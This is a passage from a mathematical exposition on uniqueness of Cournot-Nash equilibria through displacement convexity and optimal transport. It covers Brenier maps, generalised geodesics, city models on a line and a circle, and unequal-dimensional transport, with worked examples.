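Blanchet and Carlier proved that, under these assumptions, γ is an equilibrium exactly when ν minimises J and γ is an optimal coupling of μ and ν. The equilibrium is then unique, and it is pure because the travel cost satisfies the twist condition.

We already know that minimisers are equilibria, but the converse needs an extra step. At an equilibrium, J does not slope down along any mixture, but J is now convex along different paths. McCann noticed a similar gap in the theory of gases. He remarked that convexity could presumably show that the states of least energy are the only ones in which the forces balance, but the paper does not pursue this.

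Blanchet and Carlier close the gap as follows. Let ν be the action distribution of an equilibrium, let ρ be any other distribution, and follow the displaced path from ν towards ρ for a short time t. The transport and crowding terms are also convex along mixtures, so they lie above their tangents at ν. The geography term is linear along mixtures and the company term is quadratic, so one can expand them exactly. Together this gives

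J(ν_t) − J(ν) ≥ ∫ (ψ + V[ν]) d(ν_t − ν) + ½ ∬ k d(ν_t − ν) d(ν_t − ν).

The first integral is not negative, because in equilibrium ψ + V[ν] takes its lowest value wherever people go. The second may be negative, but it is small. For k = a(y − z)² it equals −a times the square of the change in the mean action. The road has length one, so nobody moves farther than t in this time, and the second integral is at least −at². Displacement convexity now gives

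J(ρ) − J(ν) ≥ ( J(ν_t) − J(ν) )/t ≥ −at.

This holds for every t, however small, so J(ρ) ≥ J(ν). For other smooth costs k, a different constant replaces a.

The smoothness of k matters. Suppose homes are spread evenly along the road, travel costs ½(x − y)², there is no crowding, and the cost of being apart is a|y − z|. If everyone is at y₀, a player who moves a distance r away adds ar to their cost of being apart and cuts their travel cost by less than r. So if a is at least 1, having everyone at y₀ is an equilibrium for every y₀ on the road. J is still strictly displacement convex, and its only minimiser has everyone at ½. The proof fails because moving the whole crowd by t makes the second integral −at instead of a multiple of t², and −at divided by t does not vanish as t → 0. A crowding cost that keeps the density bounded makes the integral of order t² again, which rules out the extra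 equilibria.

Blanchet, Mossay and Santambrogio give another proof for a model without types in which people choose where to live. They differentiate the potential directly along the displaced path. In equilibrium the cost is constant wherever people live, so small moves within the occupied area don't change the potential to first order. At the edge of the region, the derivative has the right sign because the region is convex.

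### Preferred distances

On a line, k need not be convex everywhere. Suppose people want neither to be alone nor to stand next to one another, and would ideally be a quarter of the road apart:

k(y,z) = a( |y − z| − ¼ )².

As a function of y − z, k has two valleys with a peak between them at zero. But people who move along a displaced path keep their order, so if y − z is positive at the start, it never becomes negative. Convexity along the path therefore only requires k to be convex on each side of zero, as it is here. The kink at zero does not invalidate the step from equilibria to minimisers, because it comes from the term −½a|y − z|, whose energy is convex along mixtures.

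The energy of k as a whole is not convex when distributions are mixed. It is a/32 if everyone is at 0 or everyone is at 1, but 5a/32 if half are at each.

Carlen, Carvalho and colleagues (2008), in *Displacement convexity and minimal fronts at phase boundaries*, credit the observation about order to Gordon Blower. They use it to study how a substance passes from one phase to another, such as from vapour to liquid, and prove that every critical point among the monotone profiles is a minimiser. They also treat mixtures of two substances, where the shortcut is not available because each substance moves by its own map and a particle of one may overtake a particle of the other. The interaction then has to be convex on the whole line. The same requirement applies to games with two populations that move separately.

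Blanchet (2016), in *Applications du transport optimal dans les jeux à potentiel*, states that the equilibrium is unique when k is a convex function of the distance |y − z|, travel costs are quadratic, and the crowding term is a logarithm or a power with exponent at least one. On a line, this result covers the example of preferred distances.

### Computing with percentiles

Displacement convexity becomes ordinary convexity when we describe a population by its quantile function. Let G be the quantile function of ν, so that a share q of the players are at or to the left of G(q), and let H be the corresponding function for their homes, whose distribution is μ. Since players keep their order, the one whose home is at H(q) goes to G(q). Along a displaced path from G₀ to G₁, the quantile function is (1 − t)G₀ + tG₁, which is a straight line between the two functions.

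For travel costs ½(x − y)² and logarithmic crowding, the potential becomes

J = ½ ∫ (G − H)² dq − ∫ log G′ dq + ∫ v(G) dq + ½ ∬ k(G(q),G(r)) dq dr,

where q and r run from 0 to 1. The second term comes from the fact that the density at G(q) is 1/G′(q): where percentiles are far apart, few people live per unit of length. For another crowding cost, one replaces −log G′ by G′F(1/G′).

Blanchet and Carlier minimise this expression numerically by replacing G with its values at finitely many points and using gradient descent. Because the expression is strictly convex in G, the descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. In theory G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1, since logarithmic crowding leaves no part of the interval empty, but they relax these two conditions in their simulations.

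One simulation uses the crowding cost s⁸, the interaction 10⁻⁴(y − z)² and the geography cost (y − 10)⁴. As with the similar costs in the doctors' model, the energy may not be convex along mixtures, but it is still displacement convex. Displacement convexity also explains why the runs with logarithmic crowding reached the same equilibrium from different starting points, if the printed geography cost (y − 5)³ stands for |y − 5|³. As printed, the cost is not convex for y < 5.

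Blanchet and Carlier (2014), in *From Nash to Cournot-Nash equilibria via the Monge-Kantorovich problem*, consider players who live in two separate intervals, from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 3.7 to 3.8. The interaction cost is (y − z)²/200, and a geography cost of (y − 1.6)⁴/4 draws everybody towards 1.6. The equilibrium density of actions is continuous but has a corner where the two groups meet. Players from around 0.6 end up just to the left of this point and players from around 3.7 just to the right, so the marginal cost of travelling jumps there. Because the marginal costs have to balance on both sides, the slope of the density jumps too.

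For logarithmic crowding, the same article also gives an equation for the equilibrium map T itself. The number of people is preserved, so T′(x) = μ(x)/ν(T(x)), and the equilibrium condition expresses log ν through the travel and interaction costs. Combining the two gives

T′(x) = K μ(x) exp( c(x,T(x)) − ∫₀ˣ ∂ₓc(s,T(s)) ds + ∫ k(T(x),T(x′)) dμ(x′) ),

with T(0) = 0 and T(1) = 1. The constant K has to be chosen so that the last condition holds. The equation is non-local, because the slope of T at one point depends on where everyone else goes.

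### A Gaussian example

One case has a simple solution. Suppose the players' homes are normally distributed along an infinite line, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The travel cost is ½(x − y)², the crowding cost is log ν(y), and the cost of being apart is a(y − z)². The theorem assumes a bounded interval, so we have to check the answer directly.

Suppose that everyone's distance from the centre changes by the same factor, so that T(x) = σx/s. The actions are then normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and up to a constant a player who lives at x and goes to y pays

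½(x − y)² − y²/(2σ²) + ay².

The middle term is negative because places far from the centre are less crowded. The derivative with respect to y is

(1 + 2a − 1/σ²) y − x,

and it is zero at y = σx/s for every x exactly when

(1 + 2a)σ² − sσ − 1 = 0.

This equation has one positive solution. There, the second derivative of a player's cost is 1 + 2a − 1/σ² = s/σ, which is positive, so y = σx/s is the best of all her actions. We have an equilibrium, with

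σ = ( s + √(s² + 4(1 + 2a)) ) / ( 2(1 + 2a) ).

For s = 1 the solutions are:

| Strength of attraction, a | Spread of actions, σ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 0.243 |

With no attraction, crowding pushes people outwards, and the spread is the golden ratio. At a = ½, attraction and crowding cancel, and everybody stays at home. When a is larger, people gather, but never at a single point.

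To see that this is the only equilibrium, write G₀ for its quantile function and G for that of any other distribution with finite variance. Replace −log G′ by its tangent at G₀′, which lies below it, and integrate by parts. The terms that are linear in G − G₀ then add up to

∫ (G − G₀)( (1 + 2a − 1/σ²)G₀ − H ) dq.

This is zero, because (1 + 2a − 1/σ²)G₀ = H by the equation for σ. What remains is

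J(G) ≥ J(G₀) + ½ ∫ (G − G₀)² dq,

so G₀ is the unique minimiser. At any other equilibrium with finite variance the linear terms would vanish too, since they express the players' first-order conditions. That equilibrium would then also be the unique minimiser, which is a contradiction.

J is not convex along mixtures in this game if a is positive. Take s = 1 and two populations with standard deviation 1, one centred at −d and the other at d. An even mixture of them has a variance of 1 + d², so mixing adds ad² to the company term. It also reduces the other terms, but not by as much when d is large. The crowding term falls by at most log 2, since each half of the mixture has at least half its original density. The travel term is ½d² for each population on its own, and for the mixture it is at least

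½( √(1 + d²) − 1 )² = ½d² + 1 − √(1 + d²),

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This is a saving of less than d. For the mixture, J is therefore higher than for either population by more than

ad² − d − log 2,

which is positive once the two populations are far enough apart. With a = 1 and d = 3 it is about 5.3.

McCann notes that a normal distribution moved to another along the displaced path stays normal throughout. Here both ends have a standard deviation of 1, so the population keeps its shape as it slides from −d to d. Only the travel cost changes, so J equals ½(1 − 2t)²d² plus a constant. For d = 3, J is 4.5 lower halfway along the path than at either end.

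### Meeting in the middle

The two-town game has several equilibria when people like company enough, but the Gaussian game has only one, however large a is, because people can approach one another gradually.

Suppose everyone gathers closely around a point at distance d from a player's home. If she moves a short distance r towards home, she saves dr − ½r² in travel and loses only about ar² in company. For small enough r, the saving exceeds the loss however large a is, and she is also less crowded after the move. A crowd in the wrong place therefore drifts towards people's homes. In the two-town game, she could only go all the way home, losing everybody's company at once.

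In the Gaussian game, the average action equals the average home in every equilibrium. This follows from adding up the first-order conditions of all the players. Any two players attract each other equally in opposite directions, so the company terms cancel. The crowding terms add up to the integral of ν′ over the whole line, which is zero. Only the travel terms remain, so the average of y − x must be zero. Without a travel cost, the spread would satisfy σ² = 1/(2a), and the population would be in equilibrium wherever it was centred.

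Removing the middle of the line brings back several equilibria. Suppose homes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only two beaches are open, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. The travel cost is ½(x − y)², the crowding cost is the density, and the cost of being apart is 20(y − z)². If everyone uses the left beach and chooses the best place on it, the density varies between about 9.5 and 10.5, and nobody's total cost exceeds 11.2. Anyone who switched to the right beach would be alone there, at least 0.8 from everybody else, and would have a total cost of at least 12.8. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to use the left beach, and by symmetry it is also one for everyone to use the right beach. If the whole line were open, the same costs would give a single equilibrium.

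A connected set of actions is still not enough in general. In an example from Blanchet, Mossay and Santambrogio, people have no initial homes and choose where to live. Each person minimises β times the density where they live plus τ times their average distance from everyone else. On an infinite road, the equilibrium is a single city, unique up to a shift. On a circle of circumference 2π, an even spread is always an equilibrium, and there may be others with an odd number of identical, evenly spaced cities. If τ is eight times β, for example, there are equilibria with one, three and five cities.

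The circle has no gap, but the argument for the company term fails there. When two people walk away from each other on a circle, the distance between them grows only until they are at opposite points and then shrinks, whereas on a straight road it would keep growing. The distance on a circle is therefore not a convex function of time, which the argument requires.

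## Quadratic travel cost in several dimensions: which paths make the cost convex

On a line, optimal maps keep people in order, and the displaced path between two action distributions does not depend on where people live. Points in a plane have no such order, but for the travel cost ½|x − y|², a theorem Yann Brenier published in 1991 provides a substitute.

### Brenier's theorem

Suppose μ and ν are distributions on a bounded region and μ has a density. Brenier proved that μ and ν have exactly one optimal coupling, and that it comes from a map T = ∇u, where u is a convex function. T is the only gradient of a convex function that pushes μ forward to ν, so finding such a gradient gives the optimal map.

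The convexity of u follows from the prices. For this travel cost T(x) = x − ∇φ(x), so u(x) = ½|x|² − φ(x). Since φ(x) is the smallest value of ½|x − y|² − ψ(y),

u(x) = max over y of { x·y − (½|y|² − ψ(y)) }.

This is a maximum of functions that are linear in x, and such a maximum is convex.

On a line, the gradient of a convex function is a non-decreasing function. In the plane, the matrix of second derivatives D²u is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so near any point T can stretch or squeeze the population in two perpendicular directions but does not rotate it. For example, if homes fill a disc evenly, rotating the disc by a quarter turn spreads actions evenly over it, but staying at home gives the same spread with zero travel cost.

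### Why McCann's path is not enough

McCann's original path from ν to ρ moves everyone in a straight line at constant speed to the point assigned by the optimal map from ν to ρ. This path does not depend on μ, the distribution of where people live, whereas J contains the term ½W₂²(μ,ν). In the plane, this term need not be convex along McCann's path.

Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré (2005), in *Convex Functionals in P_p(X)*, give an example with two homes and two destinations. Half the population lives at (0,0) and half at (0,−2). In ν, half the people go to (0,0) and half to (2,1). In ρ, half go to (0,0) and half to (−2,1). The cheapest way to turn ν into ρ is to move the people at (2,1) to (0,0) and those at (0,0) to (−2,1). At time t the two groups are therefore at (2 − 2t, 1 − t) and (−2t, t). There are two ways to match these places with the two homes, and their average squared distances are

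5t² − 3t + 4.5 and 5t² − 7t + 6.5.

W₂² is the smaller of the two. The first is smaller up to t = ½ and the second after that. Each is convex, but the smaller of two convex functions need not be:

| t | W₂² on McCann's path | W₂² on a path based at μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.05 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

At both ends of the path, residents of (0,0) travel to the far resort and residents of (0,−2) travel to (0,0). McCann's path moves the first group's destination from (2,1) to (0,0) and the second group's from (0,0) to (−2,1). Past the halfway point, the total travel cost is lower if the groups exchange destinations, so at that point the slope of W₂² jumps from 2 to −2. Adding a smooth convex geography cost cannot remove this corner, however strongly convex that cost is.

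*{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* gives a simpler example, in which W₂² is even higher halfway along the path than at either end. People live at (1,0) and (−1,0), and their destinations are (t,a) and (−t,−a) with a > 1. As t goes from −1 to 1, W₂² rises from a² to a² + 1 and falls back to a².

### Paths based at people's homes

The remedy is to let each player move between the two actions that she herself would take. Let T₀ and T₁ be the Brenier maps from μ to ν and from μ to ρ, and let

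ν_t = T_t#μ, where T_t = (1 − t)T₀ + tT₁.

Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré call this path the generalised geodesic with base μ. On a line it coincides with McCann's path.

If T₀ = ∇u₀ and T₁ = ∇u₁, then T_t is the gradient of (1 − t)u₀ + tu₁, which is convex. By Brenier's theorem, T_t is therefore the optimal map from μ to ν_t, so nobody on the path ever has a reason to exchange places. Expanding the square gives

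W₂²(μ,ν_t) = (1 − t)W₂²(μ,ν) + tW₂²(μ,ρ) − t(1 − t) ∫ |T₀ − T₁|² dμ.

This is strictly convex in t unless ν and ρ are the same. In the example, residents of (0,−2) always travel to (0,0), while the destination of residents of (0,0) moves in a straight line from (2,1) to (−2,1) as t goes from 0 to 1. This gives W₂² = 2.5 + 2(1 − 2t)², shown in the last column of the table.

The maps replace the quantile functions used on the line. Each action distribution corresponds to one map from people's homes, and a generalised geodesic is a straight line between two maps.

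This correspondence requires μ to have a density. In *Transport type metrics on the space of probability measures*, Nenna and Pass (2022) consider populations concentrated along a highway or a railway. People with the same home may then go to different places, and there can be several ways to pair their old actions with their new ones, so the generalised geodesic is no longer unique. Crowding is convex along only some of these geodesics. Nenna and Pass choose those on which people move the least and prove, under certain conditions, that crowding is convex along them.

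### McCann's condition on crowding

The geography and company terms are convex along these paths for the same reason as on the line. Crowding requires more in several dimensions. McCann's condition is that

s ↦ sᵈF(s⁻ᵈ) is convex and non-increasing for s > 0,

where d is the dimension and F′ = f. If one unit of population fills a cube of side s evenly, its density is s⁻ᵈ and its crowding energy is sᵈF(s⁻ᵈ). The condition therefore describes how the energy changes as the cube grows.

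For F(ν) = ν log ν, the function is −d log s, and for F(ν) = ν^q with q > 1, it is s^(−d(q−1)). Both are convex and decreasing, so these costs satisfy the condition in every dimension. For F(ν) = −ν^m with 0 < m < 1, the function is −s^(d(1−m)), which is convex only if m ≥ 1 − 1/d. For example, −ν^(1/4) satisfies the condition on a line but not in the plane, where the function is −s^(3/2). If the population expands evenly from a square of side 1 to one of side 3, its energy halfway is −2.83, which is higher than the average of the energies at the two ends, −3.10.

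We can see why the condition is enough by following a small group of people who live near x. At time t, the map T_t has multiplied the area they occupy by det DT_t(x), where DT_t is the matrix of derivatives of T_t. The matrices DT₀ and DT₁ are symmetric without negative eigenvalues, and for such matrices (det DT_t)^(1/d) is a concave function of t. For example, if T₀ doubles distances from east to west and T₁ doubles them from north to south, each doubles the area, but the map halfway between them multiplies it by 1.5² = 2.25. Concavity means that the group's side length s at time t is at least the linear interpolation between its values at times 0 and 1. Because the energy does not increase with s and is convex in s, the group's energy at time t is at most the linear interpolation between its energies at times 0 and 1.

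### The uniqueness theorem

Blanchet and Carlier combine these facts in a theorem with the following assumptions:

- Types and actions fill the same bounded convex region Ω, μ has a positive density there, and travel costs ½|x − y|².
- The geography cost v is convex. The company cost k is symmetric and convex in the pair (y,z), and its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved.
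- The crowding cost f is continuous and increasing, F satisfies McCann's condition, and f(s) tends to minus infinity as s → 0 and to infinity as s → ∞.

As on the line, there is then exactly one equilibrium. It is pure, and its action distribution has a continuous density and is the only minimiser of J.

Ω must be convex because T_t(x) lies on the line segment between T₀(x) and T₁(x), and players must be able to stop there. Requiring k to be convex also excludes more than it did on a line. Players on a line keep their order, so even the repulsion −|y − z| has an energy that is linear along displaced paths, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out. In the plane, one player can move from one side of another to the opposite side, passing very close to her, so the trick that allowed preferred distances on the line does not work.

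The limits on f are an Inada condition, a common assumption in economics. It makes an empty place infinitely attractive, so no part of Ω is empty in equilibrium. The logarithm satisfies both the Inada condition and McCann's, but neither implies the other. A power f(s) = s^α with α > 0 satisfies McCann's condition, but f(0) is zero, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

### Why an equilibrium minimises J

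Let ν be the action distribution of an equilibrium. As before, ψ + V[ν] ≥ M at almost every point, with equality wherever people go. Every term on the left except f(ν) is bounded, so f(ν) is bounded below, and the Inada condition then gives the density a positive lower bound. People therefore go everywhere, so ψ + V[ν] = M at almost every point of Ω. Solving this equation for the density shows that it is continuous.

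The rest of the proof follows the one on the line, but now the path from ν to another distribution ρ is the generalised geodesic. After a short time t,

J(ρ) − J(ν) ≥ (1/t) ∫ (ψ + V[ν]) d(ν_t − ν) + R_t,

where R_t = (1/2t) ∬ k d(ν_t − ν) d(ν_t − ν).

The first integral is zero because ψ + V[ν] is constant. In the proof on the line, it was enough for this integral to be nonnegative, so this step also works for powers, even if they leave part of Ω empty.

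The smoothness of k controls R_t. Let

g(y) = ∫ k(y,z) d(ν_t − ν)(z) = ∫ ( k(y,T_t(x)) − k(y,T₀(x)) ) dμ(x).

If D is the diameter of Ω, nobody has moved farther than tD. If the gradient of k changes by at most L per unit of distance, the slope of g is at most LtD. The double integral in R_t equals

∫ ( g(T_t(x)) − g(T₀(x)) ) dμ(x),

which is therefore at most L(tD)² in size. Hence |R_t| ≤ ½LD²t, and letting t go to zero gives J(ρ) ≥ J(ν).

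### An equation for the equilibrium

The equilibrium also solves a partial differential equation. Take f(s) = log s and v = 0, and let T = ∇u be the equilibrium map. If u is smooth, the number of people does not change as they move, so

μ(x) = ν(∇u(x)) det D²u(x).

This is a Monge-Ampère equation, in which the unknown function appears through the determinant of its second derivatives. The density ν is also unknown, but the equilibrium condition determines it. A player who lives at x has the individual cost φ(x) + M, so

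½|x − ∇u(x)|² + log ν(∇u(x)) + ∫ k(∇u(x),∇u(z)) dμ(z) = φ(x) + M.

Substitute φ(x) = ½|x|² − u(x) and choose the free constant in u so that M = 0. Solving for ν and inserting the result in the first equation gives

μ(x) = det D²u(x) · exp( x·∇u(x) − u(x) − ½|∇u(x)|² − ∫ k(∇u(x),∇u(z)) dμ(z) ).

The boundary condition is ∇u(Ω) = Ω, since people travel to every part of Ω. Luis Caffarelli's regularity theory justifies the calculation when μ and ν are smooth and bounded away from zero on convex regions. On an interval, the equation reduces to the one for T given in the previous section. Blanchet and Carlier note that it has no explicit solution in general.

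Normal distributions on the whole plane are an exception, although the theorem does not cover unbounded regions. Let homes have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular axes, and let k(y,z) = a|y − z|². The players' first-order conditions separate into one equation for each axis, the same as on the line:

(1 + 2a)σᵢ² − sᵢσᵢ − 1 = 0.

The map multiplies each coordinate by σᵢ/sᵢ, so it is the gradient of the convex function Σ σᵢxᵢ²/(2sᵢ). Suppose that homes are three times as spread out along one axis as along the other:

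| Strength of attraction, a | σ₁ when s₁ = 3 | σ₂ when s₂ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 1.62 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The stronger the attraction, the rounder the crowd.

### A city whose residents have no fixed homes

If players have no starting locations, J has no transport term and McCann's original path is enough. This is the case in the city model that Blanchet, Mossay and Santambrogio published in the *International Economic Review*. Their model generalises Martin Beckmann's 1976 model, in which people choose where to live and value both land and contact with others.

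Crowding in this model comes from the land market. A resident who occupies an amount of land s gets utility U(s) from it, where U is increasing and concave, and spends the rest of her income on other goods. Rent adjusts until residents occupy all the land, so s = 1/ν(y) where the density is ν(y), and the rent per unit of land is U′(s). Living at y therefore costs her

f(ν(y)) = s U′(s) − U(s), with s = 1/ν(y),

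which increases with the density. She also pays W(y − z) to meet a resident of z, and v(y) measures the lack of amenities at y. If W is even, the potential is simply the interaction energy

E(ν) = ∫ F(ν(y)) dy + ½ ∬ W(y − z) dν(y) dν(z) + ∫ v dν,

where F(ν) = −νU(1/ν) plus a constant.

McCann's condition becomes a condition on U, the utility of land. On a line, a concave U is enough, but in the plane U(s²) must be concave in s. Logarithmic utility satisfies both conditions, but U(s) = s^(3/4), which gives the energy −ν^(1/4) from the earlier example, fails the one for the plane.

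If this condition holds, the region is convex, and W and v are convex, then the equilibria are exactly the minimisers of E. The equilibrium is unique if v is strictly convex. If only W is strictly convex, or U(sᵈ) is strictly concave, it is unique up to a shift of the whole city. If the region, W and v are also unchanged by rotation about a centre, then rotating a unique equilibrium gives the same equilibrium, so the city must be rotationally symmetric. Earlier studies of cities considered only symmetric equilibria from the outset, and under these assumptions no others exist.

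Blanchet and colleagues solve several examples in the plane with W(y − z) = ½τ|y − z|²:

- With U(s) = β(log s + 1) and no amenities, residents follow a normal distribution with variance β/τ in every direction.
- With a crowding cost βν(y) and a city centre, v(y) = ½α|y|², the density is a paraboloid above a disc. Since the total population is one, the radius of the disc is (4β/(π(τ + α)))^(1/4). The city therefore shrinks slowly as attraction grows.
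- If amenities decline with the distance from a straight road instead, the city is an ellipse along the road. It is √(1 + α/τ) times as long as it is wide, and it can slide along the road without ceasing to be an equilibrium.
- If people want to live near the sea, the city is part of a disc that the shore cuts off. It cannot be a whole disc inland, because the point of highest density would then be the average location of the residents, whereas the pull of the sea places it nearer the shore.

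### Cities on a circle

On a circle, the same model can have several equilibria, as the previous section mentioned. Let the circumference be 2π, the crowding cost βν(y), and the cost of access τ times the shorter distance around the circle. As a person walks past someone else, the slope of the distance between them jumps from −1 to 1. At the point opposite that person, it jumps back from 1 to −1. If A(y) is the average cost of access from y and ȳ is the point opposite y, then

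A″(y) = 2τ( ν(y) − ν(ȳ) ).

On a line the second term would be missing and A would be convex.

Wherever people live, βν + A is constant. If nobody lives opposite a city, its density therefore satisfies ν″ = −δ²ν with δ² = 2τ/β, so it is half a cosine wave of width π/δ. The number of identical, evenly spaced cities has to be odd. If it were even, each city would have another directly opposite, so ν(y) would equal ν(ȳ) and A″ would be zero. A would then be constant, and people would leave the crowded centres for the gaps.

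Ordinary convexity shows how many cities are possible. Adding a small wave with n crests to a uniform spread of residents changes the energy E in proportion to β − 4τ/n² if n is odd and to β if n is even. Blanchet and colleagues list an equilibrium with J cities for each odd J with J² < 4τ/β, and these are exactly the odd J for which a wave with J crests lowers E. If J² = 4τ/β for an odd J, the change is zero, and there is a family of equilibria with J centres and residents everywhere. If β > 4τ, every wave raises E. E is then strictly convex along mixtures, and the uniform spread is the only equilibrium, even though displacement convexity fails on a circle.

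In the previous section's example, where τ = 8β, each person's cost is about 0.39τ with a single city and more than 1.5τ in every other equilibrium. E is half this cost, so only the single city minimises E.

The crowding term is convex on a circle, because a short arc is a piece of a line, but on a curved surface it may not be. *{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* reports that the crowding energy ∫ ν log ν is displacement convex exactly when the Ricci curvature is nowhere negative. On a sphere, people who walk from one pole to the other have more room halfway. On a saddle-shaped surface, paths come closer together halfway, and crowding can be worse there than at either end.

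### Other travel costs

Some other costs reduce to the quadratic one. If travelling north or south costs more than travelling east or west, so that the cost is a weighted sum of squares, rescaling the coordinates removes the weights. The cost −x·y has the same optimal maps as ½|x − y|², because the two differ only by a function of x and a function of y. But with −x·y the transport term is linear along generalised geodesics, so uniqueness requires strict convexity from another term.

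For any other strictly convex cost C(x − y), one can still define T₀ and T₁ as the optimal maps for that cost and mix them. The previous section's bound on the transport term and the argument for geography and company still hold. Without crowding, the proof that an equilibrium minimises J also holds, so the equilibrium is unique in any dimension.

Crowding is the obstacle. For |x − y|ᵖ, the derivative matrices of optimal maps still have no negative eigenvalues, but they need not be symmetric if p ≠ 2. With p = 8, for instance, two optimal maps from the same homes may behave near some point like

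(x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ + x₂, 2x₂) and (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, x₁ + 2x₂).

Both maps double areas, but their average multiplies areas by only 1.75. People are therefore more crowded halfway along the path than at either end, so the crowding term is not convex along it.

| Part of J in several dimensions | McCann's path | Path based at μ, quadratic cost | Path based at μ, cost \|x − y\|ᵖ with p > 1, p ≠ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
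| Travel | May fail | Strictly convex | Strictly convex |
| Geography and company | Convex | Convex | Convex |
| Crowding | Convex | Convex | May fail |

Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré prove that, for every p > 1, crowding is convex along the version of McCann's path for the cost |x − y|ᵖ. One of the two maps that this path mixes is the identity, which causes no such difficulty. But the transport term still depends on where people live. *On nonexpansiveness of metric projection operators on Wasserstein spaces* (2020) notes that there is very little work on the curvature of these spaces of distributions when p ≠ 2.

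A third option is to mix the Kantorovich potentials instead of the maps, which is equivalent for the quadratic cost. *Nonnegative cross-curvature in infinite dimensions* (2024) studies a wider class of costs for which certain sets of potentials are convex, so that mixing them gives potentials again. But players on such a path need not move in straight lines, so the convexity of v and k no longer guarantees that the geography and company terms are convex. If crowding is strong enough to make E convex along mixtures, these other paths are not needed, and every equilibrium minimises J whatever the travel cost.

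## Players who differ in more ways than they can act

The uniqueness theorem in the previous section assumes that types and actions fill the same region. In many games, however, players differ in several ways but choose only one number. *A note on Cournot-Nash equilibria and Optimal Transport between unequal dimensions* (Nenna and Pass, 2022) gives the example of physicians who differ in age, university and home town but care about only one feature of the town where they practise, its population.

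When types have m dimensions and actions have n < m, minimisers of J are still equilibria, strong crowding still makes every equilibrium a minimiser, and the twist condition still makes players of the same type choose the same action. But an action no longer identifies a type. The types of the players who choose a given action typically form a set of dimension m − n. If types are two-dimensional and actions are one-dimensional, this set is a curve, and solving the transport problem means finding these curves.

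### Solving the transport problem level by level

Suppose consumers differ in income x₁ and taste x₂, and each chooses a quality y between 0 and 1. Types are spread evenly over the region 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 − x₂, whose shape keeps the algebra short. A consumer's own cost is

c(x,y) = ¼y² − x₁y − ½x₂y².

The first term is the price, and the other two are the benefits of quality to people with money and to people with taste.

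Now fix the distribution of qualities ν, and let N(y) be the share of consumers who get quality y or less. On the pairs that an optimal coupling matches, y minimises c(x,y) − ψ(y), so ∂c/∂y equals the slope of the price ψ. Call this slope ℓ(y). The consumers who get quality y then lie on the straight line

x₁ + x₂y = ½y − ℓ(y).

People to the left of the line should get lower qualities, so their share must be N(y). If the line runs from the bottom edge of the region to the top, the area to its left is −ℓ(y). The whole region has area 3/2, so ℓ(y) = −(3/2)N(y), which solves the problem. For example, if qualities are spread evenly, the line for quality y runs from (2y, 0) to (y, 1). Quality ½ goes both to people with income 1 and no taste and to people with income ½ and the strongest taste.

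This works only if the lines do not cross, since a type at a crossing would get two qualities. Pierre-André Chiappori, Robert McCann and Brendan Pass generalised this requirement. For each action y, let X(y) be the set of types with ∂c/∂y ≥ ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is chosen so that μ(X(y)) = N(y). The model is nested if, whenever y₀ < y₁ and some players choose actions between them, X(y₀) lies inside X(y₁) and does not touch the curve for y₁, where ∂c/∂y = ℓ(y₁). They proved that if the model is nested, assigning the types on each curve to that curve's action gives the only optimal coupling.

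In the example, the line tilts as y rises, and its top end is at x₁ = (3/2)N(y) − ½y. This end moves to the right only if N grows more than a third as fast as y. The model is therefore nested if the density of qualities is above ⅓ everywhere. If too few consumers get the qualities in some interval, the tilt moves the top end back to the left, and the lines cross near the top edge.

Nenna and Pass (2019), in *Variational problems involving unequal dimensional optimal transport*, turn this into a general test. They define the minimal mass difference as the smallest share of players that can lie between the curves for y₀ and y₁ without the curves crossing. Here it is at most (y₁ − y₀)/3. The model is nested if ν gives every interval of actions more than its minimal mass difference. If income and taste affected choices only through a single index, the curves would be the same for every y and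 the minimal mass difference would be zero, so the model would be nested for every ν that gives each interval some players.

A model that is not nested may still have a simple solution. In an example that Nenna and Pass repeat from earlier work, types are spread evenly over a sector of a disc, actions are spread evenly along its arc, and the cost is the squared distance between them. The optimal plan sends each type straight outwards to the arc. If the sector is less than half the disc, the model is nested. In a larger sector, for some actions, the line through the action and the centre also meets types on the opposite side of the centre. Those types satisfy the same first-order condition, but the action is the worst one for them. The level-by-level method includes them and so gives the wrong answer.

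### From the curves to an equilibrium

In a game ν is unknown, so we need a second equation. Let the crowding cost be log ν(y). In equilibrium ψ + log ν is constant, which gives ℓ = −ν′/ν. Combining this with ℓ = −(3/2)N, we get

N″ = (3/2) N N′, with N(0) = 0 and N(1) = 1.

The solution is N(y) = (4q/3) tan(qy), where q tan q = ¾ and so q ≈ 0.771.

| Quality | Density of consumers | Share at or below this quality | Income of choosers with x₂ = 0 | Income of choosers with x₂ = 1 |
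|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The density stays well above ⅓, so the model is nested. We can also check the equilibrium directly. The second derivative of a consumer's individual cost with respect to y is ½ − x₂ + (3/2)ν(y). This is at least 0.69, so each consumer has only one best quality.

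For a general nested model with one-dimensional actions, Nenna and Pass use the equation

ν(y) = ∫ ( ∂²c/∂y² − ℓ′(y) ) / |∇ₓ ∂c/∂y| · μ(x) dx,

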